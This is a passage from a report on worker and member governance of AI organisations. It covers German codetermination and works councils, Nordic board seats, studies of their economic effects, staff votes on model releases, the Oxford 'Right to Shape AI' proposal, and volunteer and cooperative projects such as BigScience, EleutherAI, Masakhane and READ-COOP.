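| 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | Shareholders' side, by majority |
| More than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose |
| Coal and steel, more than 1,000 employees | Half, not counting a neutral member | The neutral member |

The *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004) sets the one-third share, and the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) sets the half share. Coal and steel companies follow an older law, under which the neutral member chairs the board, according to the metalworkers' union IG Metall.

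Under the 1976 Act, a board first tries to elect its chair by a two-thirds majority. If that fails, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the workers' representatives choose the vice-chair. If a later board vote is tied, the board votes again, and if the second vote is also tied, the chair gets an extra vote. The shareholders' side therefore wins whenever it stays united. The workers' side may find it harder to stay united, because one of its seats goes to a senior manager and two or three go to trade union representatives.

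Worker representatives cannot by themselves stop the board from dismissing a chief executive, but they can delay the decision and make the other side argue its case. Appointing or dismissing an executive takes two thirds of the board's votes at the first attempt. If the vote falls short, a four-member committee has up to a month to make a proposal. An ordinary majority is then enough, and in a further vote the chair can break a tie.

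### What a works council can stop

Works councils deal with the daily running of a workplace, and staff can elect one in all but the smallest workplaces. The councils' rights over AI range from a near-veto to a right to information, according to the law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026).

| What the employer wants to do | What the works council can do |
|---|---|
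| Introduce an AI tool capable of monitoring staff | Withhold consent |
| Set rules for how staff use AI | Withhold consent |
| Use AI-based criteria to assess staff or select them for redundancy | Withhold consent |
| Reorganise the company around AI | Negotiate, and insist on a plan to soften the effects on staff, but not stop the change |
| Change working processes with AI | Receive early information and give its views |
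| Use a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk | Receive information beforehand |

If the council withholds consent, either side can turn to a conciliation committee, whose decision can replace that consent. Until the committee decides, a labour court may order the employer to suspend the tool, and staff may be entitled to ignore instructions based on it. Since 2021 the council has also had the right to call in an expert, at the employer's expense, when it needs one to assess AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of Works Council Modernization Act including requirements for AI use*.

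These rights concern how a company treats its own staff. Suppose a laboratory in Munich wants to sell a new model and also use it to review its engineers' code. The works council could hold up the code reviews, because the tool would record how well each engineer performs, but the council would have no say over the sale. Laboratories often use models internally before releasing them, so the council might learn about a powerful model before its release. It could bargain over surveillance and workload, but not over the risk that the model might help someone make a weapon.

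Even this influence may shrink. Covington expects changes because Germany's governing coalition wants to let employers introduce AI more quickly. It has left it to employers' associations and unions to develop proposals, and says it will respect codetermination.

### Minority seats in the Nordic countries

Swedish workers get board seats in much smaller companies than German workers do. Under a 1987 law, local unions can appoint two directors in a company with at least 25 employees, and three if it has at least 1,000 and operates in several industries. Worker directors may not outnumber the other directors, and they are nearly always a minority. Because unions appoint them, employees outside the union have no vote, whereas in Germany they do. Swedish worker directors sit on the company's only board, which both sets strategy and supervises managers.

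Norwegian workers can demand one director in a company with 30 employees and at least two in a company with more than 50. In Finland, workers in companies with at least 150 employees have had a right to representation since 1991. If they and the employer cannot agree on what form it takes, the workers get a fifth of the seats on a board or management team. Most Finnish companies have agreed on something weaker, such as an advisory council or a seat without a full vote.

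Worker directors can be influential even as a minority. In a 2013 European survey, worker representatives in Sweden and Germany reported some of the greatest influence over their managers' most important recent decision, while those in Finland reported some of the least. The survey covered works councillors and other workplace representatives as well as directors, so it cannot show how much of Sweden's high score comes from board seats.

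### Effects on pay, investment and jobs

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that codetermination would ruin companies. They argued that workers with control would take the returns on new machines as higher wages, and that investors who expected this would stop paying for machines. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

A German reform made it possible to test the prediction. Before August 1994, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. The reform abolished this rule for new corporations with 500 or fewer employees, but existing ones had to keep their worker directors. The cut-off date came from a last-minute political compromise, so companies had little chance to plan around it. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared corporations founded up to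 two years before or after the cut-off, using West German social security records and company accounts. As a check, it looked for similar differences among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) studied the effects of Finland's law on companies with 50 to 250 employees, using data from 1988 to 1997. It measured how companies above the law's threshold of 150 employees changed relative to smaller ones after the law took effect. The 2025 journal version reached the same main conclusions.

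*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) compared workers in Norwegian companies with just under and just over 30 employees. The sample for this test had about 627,000 workers in companies with 10 to 50 employees.

| Outcome | Germany: a third of seats against none | Finland: a right to representation | Norway: a right to one director |
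|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0.4 to 2.3 per cent higher, not significant | Pay premium 1.6 per cent higher, marginally significant | 0.9 per cent lower, not significant |
| Output per worker | 2 to 8 per cent higher, not significant | About 7 per cent higher, significant | No significant effect |
| Investment | Fixed assets per worker 56 to 80 per cent higher, partly significant | Capital per worker higher, at most marginally significant | No significant effect |
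| Staff turnover | Not tested directly; no clear change in staff numbers | Layoffs 2.2 percentage points lower, significant; no clear change in people leaving for other jobs | No significant effect |

The German results make a collapse in investment very unlikely, but the size of any increase is uncertain. The estimate for fixed assets per worker was significant at the 5 per cent level when the economists allowed for trends in each industry, but only at the 10 per cent level otherwise. The estimate for total fixed assets was about as large but not significant. Contrary to the first step of the hold-up argument, workers did not capture a larger share of what their companies produced.

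Norwegians who moved to a company with worker directors earned about 4 per cent more than former colleagues who moved to one without. The difference appears to come from company size and union membership rather than representation, because it disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for those two factors. Larger, more unionised companies pay better and are also more likely to have worker directors.

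The test at the 30-employee threshold is weaker than its sample size suggests. Crossing the threshold raised the share of workers with a representative on the board only from about 8 to 16 per cent, even among companies that had stayed on the same side of it for two years. If a worker director raised wages by 5 per cent, average wages at the threshold would rise by less than half a per cent, which would be easy to miss. Blandhol and colleagues therefore also followed staff at 789 companies that adopted worker directors at different times, and found no significant change in the staff's pay.

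In Finland, the gain in productivity came from a system that gave workers very little control. Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 worker representatives, and fewer than 5 per cent thought they could affect strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. Representatives said their job was mainly to pass information between staff and managers. The study is therefore good evidence for consulting staff, but it cannot show what happens when staff can overrule managers. The deep recession of the early 1990s, when far more jobs than usual were at risk, may also partly explain the drop in layoffs.

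There is less evidence on giving workers half the seats. Blandhol and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid that compared German companies around the threshold of 2,000 employees and found no significant effect on average wages. The coal and steel law of 1951, which gives shareholders no casting vote, may have had a larger effect. Jäger and colleagues cite Jan Svejnar's estimate that it raised wages by 6 per cent, although the estimate is based on industry averages. Who holds the casting vote may matter more than whether workers have a third of the seats or half.

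### How an AI laboratory differs

All three studies examined how worker representation affects a company and its staff, and their main results do not cover harm to outsiders. Finnish representatives most often named good working conditions and avoiding layoffs as their goals. Representatives with those goals at an AI laboratory might vote to release a model if delaying it would lead to layoffs. Workers have a direct reason to oppose some dangers, such as a leak at their chemical plant. But a model that helps someone attack a power grid abroad endangers the engineers who built it no more than anyone else.

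The studies also contain little about the choice of research goals. Jäger and colleagues left out companies in scientific research because German codetermination law exempts organisations with mainly scientific aims. If worker directors do favour investment, they may be more patient than shareholders, which could help safety research that takes a decade to produce results. The same patience could lead them to support more data centres and larger training runs, since an AI company's fixed assets include many chips.

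The hold-up argument's prediction changes most when staff own valuable shares. The argument assumes a conflict between workers who want wages and investors who want returns, but an engineer with $5 million in company stock wants both, and so has little reason to block investment in the company or delay a profitable launch. A receptionist with few shares might vote more like a German factory worker.

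The companies studied also differ in size from large AI laboratories. Fewer than 7 per cent of the German corporations without worker directors ever reached 500 employees, and the Finnish and Norwegian comparisons were also between small or medium-sized companies. A director who may know most of the staff in a company of 40 would need a union or a works council to learn what people thought in a laboratory of several thousand, and without one might have less influence than these studies suggest.

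### AI developers in Germany

The business software company SAP, which sells an AI assistant called Joule, is the clearest example of an AI developer with strong codetermination. Worker representatives hold half the seats on its supervisory board. SAP has the legal form of a European company, so the 1976 Act does not apply to it directly. An agreement between the company and its staff sets the rules for representation instead, and a company cannot get rid of its worker directors by converting to this form.

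Worker representatives hold half the seats on SAP's supervisory board, but this does not show whether they have changed the company's decisions about AI. Supervisory boards meet in private, and Jäger and colleagues note that their votes are often unanimous even with worker representatives present. A representative might have got a product changed before the vote or simply approved it. SAP also builds many of its AI products on models from other companies. Its worker representatives could question which models it buys, but they have no say in how those companies train them.

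Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that became known for training its own language models, is closer to a frontier laboratory in its work but much smaller, with a few hundred employees in 2025. Workers at a limited liability company can elect members of its supervisory board only if it has more than 500 employees, so Aleph Alpha's headcount alone would not have given its staff that right. They could still elect a works council. If a large German group controlled such a laboratory, the laboratory's staff could help elect the parent company's supervisory board, though they might be a few hundred voters among many thousands.

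A German laboratory with more than 500 employees might seek an exemption from the rules on board seats by claiming scientific aims, but the exemption covers only companies that pursue such aims "directly and essentially". A charitable research institute would have a good case, while a company that sells access to its models would have a harder time. The German rules on board seats do not apply to American corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their staff in Germany can elect works councils, but those councils cannot bargain over a release that executives in San Francisco approve.

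### The Oxford proposal

*Towards a Right to Shape AI*, a proposal from an Oxford conference in June 2026, would go further than German law. It recommends that workers elect a third of the board in companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. It also recommends that governments give tax advantages and public contracts to companies that share power with their workers, and penalise companies that do not. The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, whose members include Isabelle Ferreras, wrote the paper and drew its proposals from a report for Spain's labour ministry.

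The committee cites Sweden as its model for giving workers one-third of board seats, and the German coal and steel industry as its model for giving them half. The Swedish comparison is loose, because Swedish law guarantees workers a set number of directors rather than a share of the seats. The German model has larger consequences, because it suggests that the board would have a neutral member instead of a chair who can break ties for the shareholders.

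On a board with seven seats, like Anthropic's, two staff directors would make up slightly less than a third of the board and three would make up more than a third. Seven seats can't be split equally, so giving staff half would require a neutral seventh member or an eighth seat. The table assumes that all the staff directors want to stop a release, the other directors start out in favour of it, and everyone votes.

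| Board | Others they must persuade if the release needs the board's approval | Others they must persuade if the chief executive has already approved it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staff, 5 others | 2 | 2 |
| 3 staff, 4 others | 1 | 1 |
| 3 staff, 3 for investors, 1 neutral | 1 | 1 |
| 4 staff, 4 others, with a chair from the others who breaks ties | 1 | 1 |
| 4 staff, 4 others, with nobody to break ties | 0 | 1 |

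Only the last board gives staff a veto over a release, and only if the release needs the board's approval. At OpenAI, the chief executive approves releases, and a tied board vote would leave that approval in place. Staff with half the seats would therefore need one more director's vote to overturn it.

The effect of staff directors also depends on whose seats they take. Suppose a board of seven would approve a release by four votes to three. Two staff directors who oppose the release would defeat it by five votes to two if they replaced two of its supporters, but wouldn't change the result if they replaced two of its opponents.

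Giving staff three seats on Anthropic's board would end the trust's majority unless they took all three seats that shareholders now fill. If staff and investors each had three seats and a neutral member had the seventh, the trust could not have a majority unless it also chose the directors for one of those groups. The law would then weaken the trust in favour of employees who own Anthropic stock.

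When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the company had about 770 employees, so the proposal would have given them a third of the seats. Adding three staff directors to the existing six would have achieved this. If those three had shared the view of the 97 per cent of employees who later signed the letter, the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman would have lost by five votes to four. Even if Altman had abstained, a four-four tie would have kept him in his job. Unlike the signatories, the staff directors would have heard the case against him before choosing a side. OpenAI now has more than 10,000 employees, so under the proposal they would elect half its board.

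**Counting the workforce.** The committee wants companies to identify the subcontractors' staff who label their data and, as in Ferreras's earlier plan, to give them a say. A laboratory with 800 employees would have to give staff a third of its board seats. If it also had to count 300 people who label data only for its models, its workforce would pass 1,000 and workers would get half the seats. The data workers would have about 27 per cent of the votes for those seats, enough to influence who won them. The committee admits that identifying all the data workers would be "immensely difficult", and that part-time contractors may need a different weight from full-time staff.

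Under the proposal, works councils could veto AI systems that affect hiring, monitoring, production or almost any other part of working life. In multinational companies, this right would extend to European works councils, which currently can only receive information and give their views. Each system would need majority approval from both the board and the council.

In most companies this veto would apply to office software. In a frontier laboratory it could cover AI agents that write code and run experiments, because those agents change researchers' daily work. Staff could then slow the automation of AI research, though they could not veto the sale of a finished model to customers. They might use the veto mainly to protect their jobs, but the delay would also give people more time to check what the agents were doing. A laboratory could avoid the veto by running the agents from an office outside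 Europe.

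## Research projects run by their members

Worker directors and works councils share control with a company's owners, but some AI research projects have no shareholders and few or no employees, so the people who do the work can in principle decide everything themselves. BigScience brought volunteers together in 2021 and 2022 to train one language model. Masakhane builds translation tools for African languages, and EleutherAI grew out of an open chat server. READ-COOP, which sells software that reads old handwriting, belongs to people and institutions that use the software.

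### How BigScience recruited its volunteers

BigScience began with talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the managers of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with close to 2,700 graphics processors. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), an account by some of the organisers, the talks soon settled on building a language model with about 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Private companies trained most models of that size without oversight from outside researchers. The organisers applied for a public grant of computing time and named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values.

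The founders therefore made the biggest decision, to build a large language model, before most participants had heard of the project. Volunteers could still influence the model's training data, how it was tested and the terms on which others could use it. The model, BLOOM, came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, report that it was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, at a time when most large models were trained mainly on English.

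More than 1,200 people registered. The organisers could trace a direct contribution to the published results for 365 of them. The 308 contributors whose locations were known lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. The organisers had looked for participants beyond their own contacts while the project's goals were still open to change. They approached grassroots organisations, internet-rights groups, national libraries and universities, explained where each person's expertise might fit, and offered a video call. People who joined became guests on Hugging Face's Slack workspace, where they could enter the channels of their chosen working groups.

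### Thirty working groups and a consensus rule

The project started with ten working groups and ended with 30, because participants could set up a new one when they saw a need. Some groups collected and cleaned the training text, while others designed the model, ran the supercomputer, tested the results or studied the law. Each group had a few chairs who organised its work, and the chairs of all the groups held regular calls. Anyone in the project could normally read a group's documents, but only its members could edit them. Programmers settled many technical questions on GitHub, a site where people propose changes to code and review each other's proposals.

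Groups made decisions by consensus. Before moving on, a group had to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by the decision or had relevant expertise. Chairs were responsible for telling people in other groups about upcoming decisions that concerned them.

This is a small-scale version of the all-affected principle that Chan considered for AI companies. It would give an Arabic speaker a strong say over the Arabic training text but little say over how to split the calculations between processors. It does not give everyone an equal vote, and somebody has to judge who is affected and whether the group has really dealt with a concern. The chairs were best placed to do that. The organisers tried to recruit chairs from varied backgrounds and asked participants what would make it easier for them to serve. This probably made the leadership more diverse, but Akiki and colleagues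 don't describe any elections for chairs.

### The charter and the licence

The ethical charter needed more discussion than most technical choices. Its drafters accepted that participants would rank the project's values differently, as long as nobody treated any of them as unimportant. They also separated values they considered permanent, such as inclusivity, from values that helped achieve the permanent ones and that the project could later replace, such as working across disciplines.

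People felt strongly about the definitions, so the charter's drafters alternated between live meetings and written comments. Participation was hard to get at first but rose once there was a draft to criticise. The project then adopted the latest version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debates but gave them less room to object to particular points. Everyone could answer the questionnaire on the same terms, but those with time to attend the meetings had more influence over what the charter said.

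BLOOM's licence lets anyone download the model but sets conditions on how they use it. It came from the group for ethical and legal scholarship, which also ran a week-long event where 30 legal scholars examined the law in different countries. Akiki and colleagues do not mention a project-wide vote on the licence, so it probably rested on the group's expertise and the general rule of consensus. Once people had copies of BLOOM, the licence was almost the only control left over it. BigScience had no legal existence, so only whoever held the rights to the model could enforce the licence in court.

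### When the groups could not agree

Consensus works badly against a deadline, and the volunteers had to have the training text ready when time on the supercomputer became available. They had to do much of the work at the same time, with mixed success. Ideally, they would have agreed on rules for handling data, then found sources, then prepared and analysed the text, and used the analysis to improve the rules.

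Suppose the group responsible for data rules wanted three more weeks to check whether the project could use a newspaper archive, the engineers needed the text by Friday, and neither group could overrule the other. If they still disagreed on Friday, the engineers would have to start without the archive or leave an expensive machine idle. The deadline would therefore favour whichever side could accept what happened without an agreement.

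When BigScience needed a decision and consensus was too slow, Hugging Face usually put some of its own resources into solving the problem, according to Akiki and colleagues. They do not describe any individual dispute. Hugging Face also employed two people, one full-time and one part-time, to manage the project. The organisers thought it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help.

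Hugging Face had much more practical power than its formal position suggested, because it owned the chat system and its staff could work on BigScience during office hours. An employee who finishes a task that volunteers have left half done usually also settles the details. Three of the seven people who wrote the account worked for Hugging Face, which makes their admission of dependence more convincing, but a volunteer who lost an argument to the company's staff might tell the story differently.

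The supercomputer grant limited how large a model BigScience's volunteers could train and when, but left them free to choose the languages and write the licence. The public funder had less influence over the content than a company selling its model might have had, although the organisers had promised openness and inclusion to get the grant.

The organisers considered turning BigScience into a legal entity that could raise money and hire staff, but this would have taken too long. Staying informal let people from industry join without asking several layers of management, though companies with strict legal departments found it harder to take part. Without a legal entity, BigScience had no way to pay contributors or cover costs such as data licence fees.

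After the project ended, 24 participants answered a survey. Almost 70 per cent said they would join a similar project, and nobody ruled it out. Asked what should change, most wanted more funding, the chance to join earlier and "a bit more steering". The request for more leadership is striking in such an open project. People who felt ignored or had drifted away were less likely to answer, so we can learn little about them from the survey.

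BigScience's organised work ended with a workshop in May 2022, although some groups continued and others began new projects, including BigCode. BigScience lasted only about a year and a half, too short a time to show whether participants could replace leaders who stayed too long.

### Masakhane's shared agenda

Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, and had a different reason for involving outsiders. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers who cannot read a language struggle to find good text in it or notice when a translation is wrong. At five major conferences on language technology in 2018, only five of 2,695 affiliations were with African institutions. About 98 million people spoke Kiswahili in 2020, but the Kiswahili Wikipedia had only 59,000 articles,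 and Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had none.

Ferreras's argument from what workers know has a stronger practical basis here, because the people running a translation project can't tell whether its product works if they ignore the only people who can read its output.

Anyone could join, whatever their qualifications. Participants had no fixed roles, so someone who came to translate school materials could learn to train models, with help from more experienced researchers abroad. Those researchers learned about African languages and the people who needed translations. The community published the agendas of its meetings and reading groups and let participants vote on them. It also shared notes from its weekly video meetings, so people who missed a few could keep up.

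Masakhane had no product deadline, and votes on its agenda influenced which research questions the group took up. Its participants could therefore affect the choice of goals more than BigScience's volunteers, who joined a project that already had a goal. Within about a year, Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They had produced translation benchmarks, which are standard tests with published results, for over 30 languages, and people had checked the translations for about a third of those languages. In a voluntary survey, 86.5 per cent of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. These results come from the community's own members and cover an enthusiastic first year, so they are better evidence that this way of working can start quickly than that it lasts.

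Masakhane also shared the credit. Its members put the mathematical symbol ∀, which means "for all", first in the list of authors to represent the whole community. *Masakhane* (2020), a short paper about the project, lists the individual authors in random order to protest the status attached to author order. BigScience instead listed 35 "major contributors" first in its paper on BLOOM and listed others by task. In unpaid work, credit is a large part of the reward. A ranking helps the people who did the most work get jobs, but somebody must also decide who counts as a major contributor.

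### EleutherAI from chat server to nonprofit

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of programmers, hobbyists and researchers who wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. They met on Discord, a chat service. Anyone could join the server, and there was no formal membership. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explain in *EleutherAI* that all the channels were open to everyone except a few for administration and moderation.

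A typical project went through these steps:

1. Someone had an idea, often after reading a new paper, and ran a first experiment alone.
2. If others were interested, the person recruited volunteers.
3. Once the plan was clear, the team asked for some of EleutherAI's shared computing power.
4. The project might get its own channel, where passers-by could read along and offer help.

EleutherAI's volunteers produced several of the largest language models then available to the public, ending with a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022. They also built the Pile, a large collection of training text, and a toolkit that many other groups adopted for testing language models.

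EleutherAI participants could start a project without anyone's permission, which gave them a lot of freedom at the first of the four steps in any decision. The important approval came later, when a team asked for chips. If two teams wanted the same chips, everyone could argue in an open chat channel about who should get them, but someone still had to choose. Phang and colleagues describe no vote on such requests and no election of the people who ran the server. EleutherAI was much more open than a company, but letting participants read and comment on everything is closer to consulting them than to giving them an equal vote.

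EleutherAI's researchers contrasted their public server with BigScience's Slack, which outsiders could join only by invitation. They accepted two drawbacks of working in public. Better-funded laboratories could take an idea from the chat and publish it first, and the group could not check every conversation for information that might help someone do harm. EleutherAI thought carefully before releasing a major model but relied on shared norms for everything else, so in practice the first person to post a dangerous idea made the decision to publish it for the whole group.

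Volunteers also lost interest, finished work late or never finished it. By 2023 EleutherAI had become a nonprofit that depended on donations and grants, according to *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025). EleutherAI's backers included Hugging Face and the AI company Stability AI. In October 2024 it was still one of the few nonprofit AI laboratories in operation.

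Becoming a nonprofit gave EleutherAI directors with legal duties, whom outsiders could identify and hold to account more easily than the moderators of a chat server. Funding also gives influence to whoever controls it, since they can pay someone to work on a topic for a year, while a volunteer with an idea still has to persuade other volunteers. The change did not by itself give volunteers a vote for the directors. A nonprofit's rules can create voting members, but an election needs a list of people who may vote, and EleutherAI had deliberately avoided formal membership.

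### Buying a vote in READ-COOP

READ-COOP runs Transkribus, a service that turns pictures of old manuscripts into searchable text. On average, it misreads about one handwritten character in 20. Two European research projects costing €10.6 million paid for its early development. When the money ran out in 2019, the researchers founded READ-COOP as a European Cooperative Society in Innsbruck, though they could have set up an ordinary company with their university as a shareholder.

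Members buy shares at €250 each. READ-COOP's *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE with limited liability* (2022) fix how many votes the shares carry.

| Member | Value of shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Person who uses the service | €250 or more | 1 |
| Institution that uses the service | €1,000 | 1 |
| Institution that uses the service | €5,000 or more | 5 |
| Investor that does not use the service | Up to €25,000 | 1 |
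| Investor that does not use the service | More than €250,000 | 5 |

Investors together cannot hold more than a quarter of the votes. The voting rule for institutions departs from the usual cooperative principle of one member, one vote, but it gives money far less power than it has in an ordinary company. A national archive that put in €1 million would have the same five votes as a university that put in €5,000.

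At the general meeting, members elect directors for up to three years and can dismiss them early. They also approve the accounts and set the principles of the cooperative's strategy. Members with a tenth of the votes can demand an extra meeting. The board can leave daily business to managers, but must itself approve any contract worth more than €50,000. Changing the statutes takes three quarters of the votes cast.

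READ-COOP had 227 members in October 2024 and 255 at its general meeting in 2025. Its web page *Become a member & co-owner of Transkribus* listed more than 250 in 2026. In 2024, private individuals made up 45 per cent of members but held 10 per cent of the shares, while universities, libraries and archives held 56 per cent.

Transkribus also had 235,000 user accounts in October 2024, so fewer than one in 1,000 belonged to a member. Members get a 10 per cent discount and influence prices for all users. An amateur genealogist can join for €250 plus a yearly fee of €62.50, which is little for a library but a lot for someone who only wants to read a few family letters. READ-COOP has answered the boundary problem by letting users decide whether to pay for membership and the vote that comes with it.

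READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* promises that the cooperative reinvests every profit, but its statutes allow refunds to members. At least 15 per cent of a year's surplus must go into a reserve until the reserve reaches €30,000. The board may then propose a refund, based for example on how much members bought or how much work they did. Whatever remains goes into reserves or the next year's accounts. If the cooperative closed, members could vote to share what was left or give it to an organisation with similar aims.

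In 2020, 34 of 55 members (62 per cent) attended the general meeting or sent someone to vote for them. In 2025, 75 of 255 (29 per cent) did. That is still far higher than at the depositor-owned savings institutions Fama and Jensen described, where almost nobody came. Those present in 2025 held 41 per cent of the votes, so members with several votes were more likely to turn up. Changing the statutes requires the presence of members who hold half the votes. If too few come, a second meeting can decide with any number present, which stops absent members from blocking changes but also lets a small group rewrite the rules.

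**Staff.** READ-COOP employed 36 people in October 2024, many of them part-time. Seven of them were members, and two of the five directors were employees. Staff therefore had a say, but the cooperative belongs mainly to its customers, whose interests can differ from the staff's. Earlier that year it had reduced its workforce slightly to cut staff costs from 85 to 70 per cent of turnover.

In their account of READ-COOP, Terras and colleagues, most of whom were on its board, credited the cooperative form with much of its success. One referee, Thibault Clérice of the French research institute Inria, did not approve the first version. Clérice pointed out that Transkribus was the first easy-to-use service of its kind and that customers could not take the models they trained there to a competitor, both of which would help an ordinary company grow too. Clérice also questioned how strong the argument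 was if members joined mainly for the discount. In a survey of 34 members, seven gave the discount as a reason for joining, but people who answer such surveys are likely to be the most enthusiastic. Terras and colleagues revised the paper and accepted that READ-COOP might be an exception. There is good evidence that a cooperative can run an AI service for several years, but only weak evidence on whether it does so better than a company would.

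### Unpaid time and leaders nobody elected

| Project | How someone joins | How the group decides | Source of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | Registers and gets an invitation | Consensus of those affected, with help from Hugging Face near deadlines | French public supercomputer |
| Masakhane | Joins freely | Votes on agendas | Free online service from Google |
| EleutherAI | Enters the chat server | Whoever starts a project leads it | Donors |
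| READ-COOP | Buys a share, with the board's approval | Votes at a general meeting and elects directors | Paid for out of income |

In the three volunteer projects, influence depended on free time. Suppose 20 volunteers can each spare two hours a week and one company employee works on the project full-time. Together, the volunteers work as many hours as the employee, but they spend many of those hours finding out what the others have done. The employee reads every message, attends every call and writes the first draft. A parent with a second job may have an equal right to object but hear of a decision only after everyone else has built on it.

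All three tried to reduce this advantage by putting discussions in writing. That helps people in distant time zones, but a large written record becomes a burden. BigScience's participants complained that latecomers struggled to find their way through so many channels and groups, and that English dominated. Answering a short questionnaire or voting once a year takes much less effort. READ-COOP's members can have an equal formal say by giving a few hours a year, while paid staff do the daily work. The drawback is that members then judge the staff's work instead of doing it themselves.

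Informal leaders are also hard to remove because they hold no office they can be voted out of. A project's founder may have the passwords, know the donors and remember why the group made each decision. Volunteers who lose confidence in the founder can complain or leave. Leaving is more effective than it would be at a company, because they can copy the published code and data and start again elsewhere. But the founder keeps any grants and agreements with chip suppliers, which the volunteers need most.

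READ-COOP has shown how to handle this. In May 2025 its founder, Günter Mühlberger, finished a term as chair, and Andy Stauder finished one as managing director. The cooperative appointed two executives to share Stauder's role, and another director became chair. Nothing suggests that members forced anyone out, but the change shows that the organisation could outlast the person who had planned it for years. A volunteer project could copy the fixed terms without becoming a cooperative. For example, it could appoint people for one year to allocate computing power, and let everyone who contributed in the past six months vote on their successors. Counting recent contributors would give the project a list of voters without charging them a fee, though it would exclude people who only had time to read along.

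### Other people's chips

Masakhane kept its models small enough for participants to train on Google Colab, a service that lets people use Google's processors through a web browser. Participants followed tutorials written for beginners. Each person could use Colab separately, so the group avoided arguments over computing power and whose experiment came first. The arrangement depended on Google keeping the service free.

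EleutherAI's donors included two cloud companies, CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, as well as Stability AI and a Google programme that lends out chips. A donor can affect such a group's plans without a board seat, because it can stop giving. OpenAI's Superalignment team was in a similar position when it had to ask executives for the chips it had been promised. A project with several donors is safer, since losing one would slow it down but not stop it.

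READ-COOP is the only one of the four that supports itself financially. It used the University of Innsbruck's computers at first, then moved everything off them, which took substantial effort. It could afford the move because it charges for Transkribus. The service had been largely free until October 2020, when READ-COOP began charging by the page. In earlier surveys, half the users had worried about how Transkribus would survive without grants. Some members still find it too expensive for large projects. READ-COOP also keeps its core software and models closed so that bigger companies cannot copy them, and several members have complained about that. EleutherAI and BigScience could publish everything partly because others paid for the chips they used.

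### Neglected work and frontier costs

The projects took on work that large companies had mostly left undone. Few companies had much to gain from translating Luo or reading 17th-century Dutch court records. BigScience could have trained a multilingual model with far fewer people by filtering an existing collection of web text, as its organisers acknowledged. They used the larger group to choose sources deliberately, study the law and let volunteers pursue side projects on medical and historical texts. EleutherAI released models whose inner workings outsiders could study, and it worked on alignment from the beginning. According to Le Scao and colleagues, it was the only non-corporate organisation outside China developing large language models before BigScience.

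Members' control explains some of these choices better than others. Masakhane's participants wanted tools for their own languages and could put them on the agenda, whereas BigScience's founders had already written inclusion into the grant application. Volunteers choose work that they enjoy or that helps their careers, which can leave dull but necessary tasks undone. BigScience needed paid project managers partly for that reason.

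None of the four could pay for frontier training today. Jean Zay's 2,700 processors were enough to train BLOOM in 2022, but OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 newer chips, at least 37 times as many. A cooperative would find it especially hard to raise the money. READ-COOP's shares are worth only about €250,000 in total if most of its individual members hold one each, and its membership fees bring in roughly €38,000 a year. Anthropic has raised $141 billion. To raise even €1 billion, READ-COOP would need 200,000 institutions to each buy 20 shares, the number that carries the maximum five votes. Investors could put in more, but the rules that protect members from investors also discourage investment, because shares earn no interest, holders cannot sell them at a profit, and votes stay capped.

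A government could pay instead, as France did for BLOOM on a much smaller scale. Public money need not come with investors' demands, but a government that spent billions would probably want a say over the model's purpose and who could use it. Members would then need more than a grant that ends when training does. They could ask for a contract that guarantees computing time for several years and specifies who may choose the research, so that the funder could not change the goal by threatening to cut off their computing.

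Secrecy would be another difficulty. BigScience's volunteers joined to publish a model, and EleutherAI's did their research in public. If members trained a model that could break into well-defended computer networks, they would have to keep some test results from most of their colleagues and perhaps cancel the release that had attracted them to the project. A member-owned organisation can keep secrets. READ-COOP's rules, for example, bind members to confidentiality and let the board withhold information that would harm the cooperative. But members cannot judge a release without seeing the test results, so they would have to elect a few people to read the results and decide for them. Those people would need enough time and technical help to question the staff who trained the model.

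## Whether a single goal such as AGI distorts priorities

The volunteers behind Masakhane and BigScience worked on languages that larger developors had mostly neglected. One possible reason for such neglect is that the richest AI companies, and many researchers outside them, pursue a single overriding goal, AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues that focusing on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals. The 16 people who wrote it work at universities, nonprofits and companies, including Google and Hugging Face.

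### Six traps and three remedies

They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing goals well. They think talk of AGI makes each one worse, though all six also exist elsewhere in AI research.

- **Illusion of consensus.** A shared word hides disagreement about what people want. Two laboratories may both claim to be building AGI when one means software that can do office work and the other means a machine that learns a new game as fast as a child.
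- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute. One group of researchers found that a model could link particular objects with their wider visual context. They called this evidence of "imagination" without asking whether it matched the human ability of that name.
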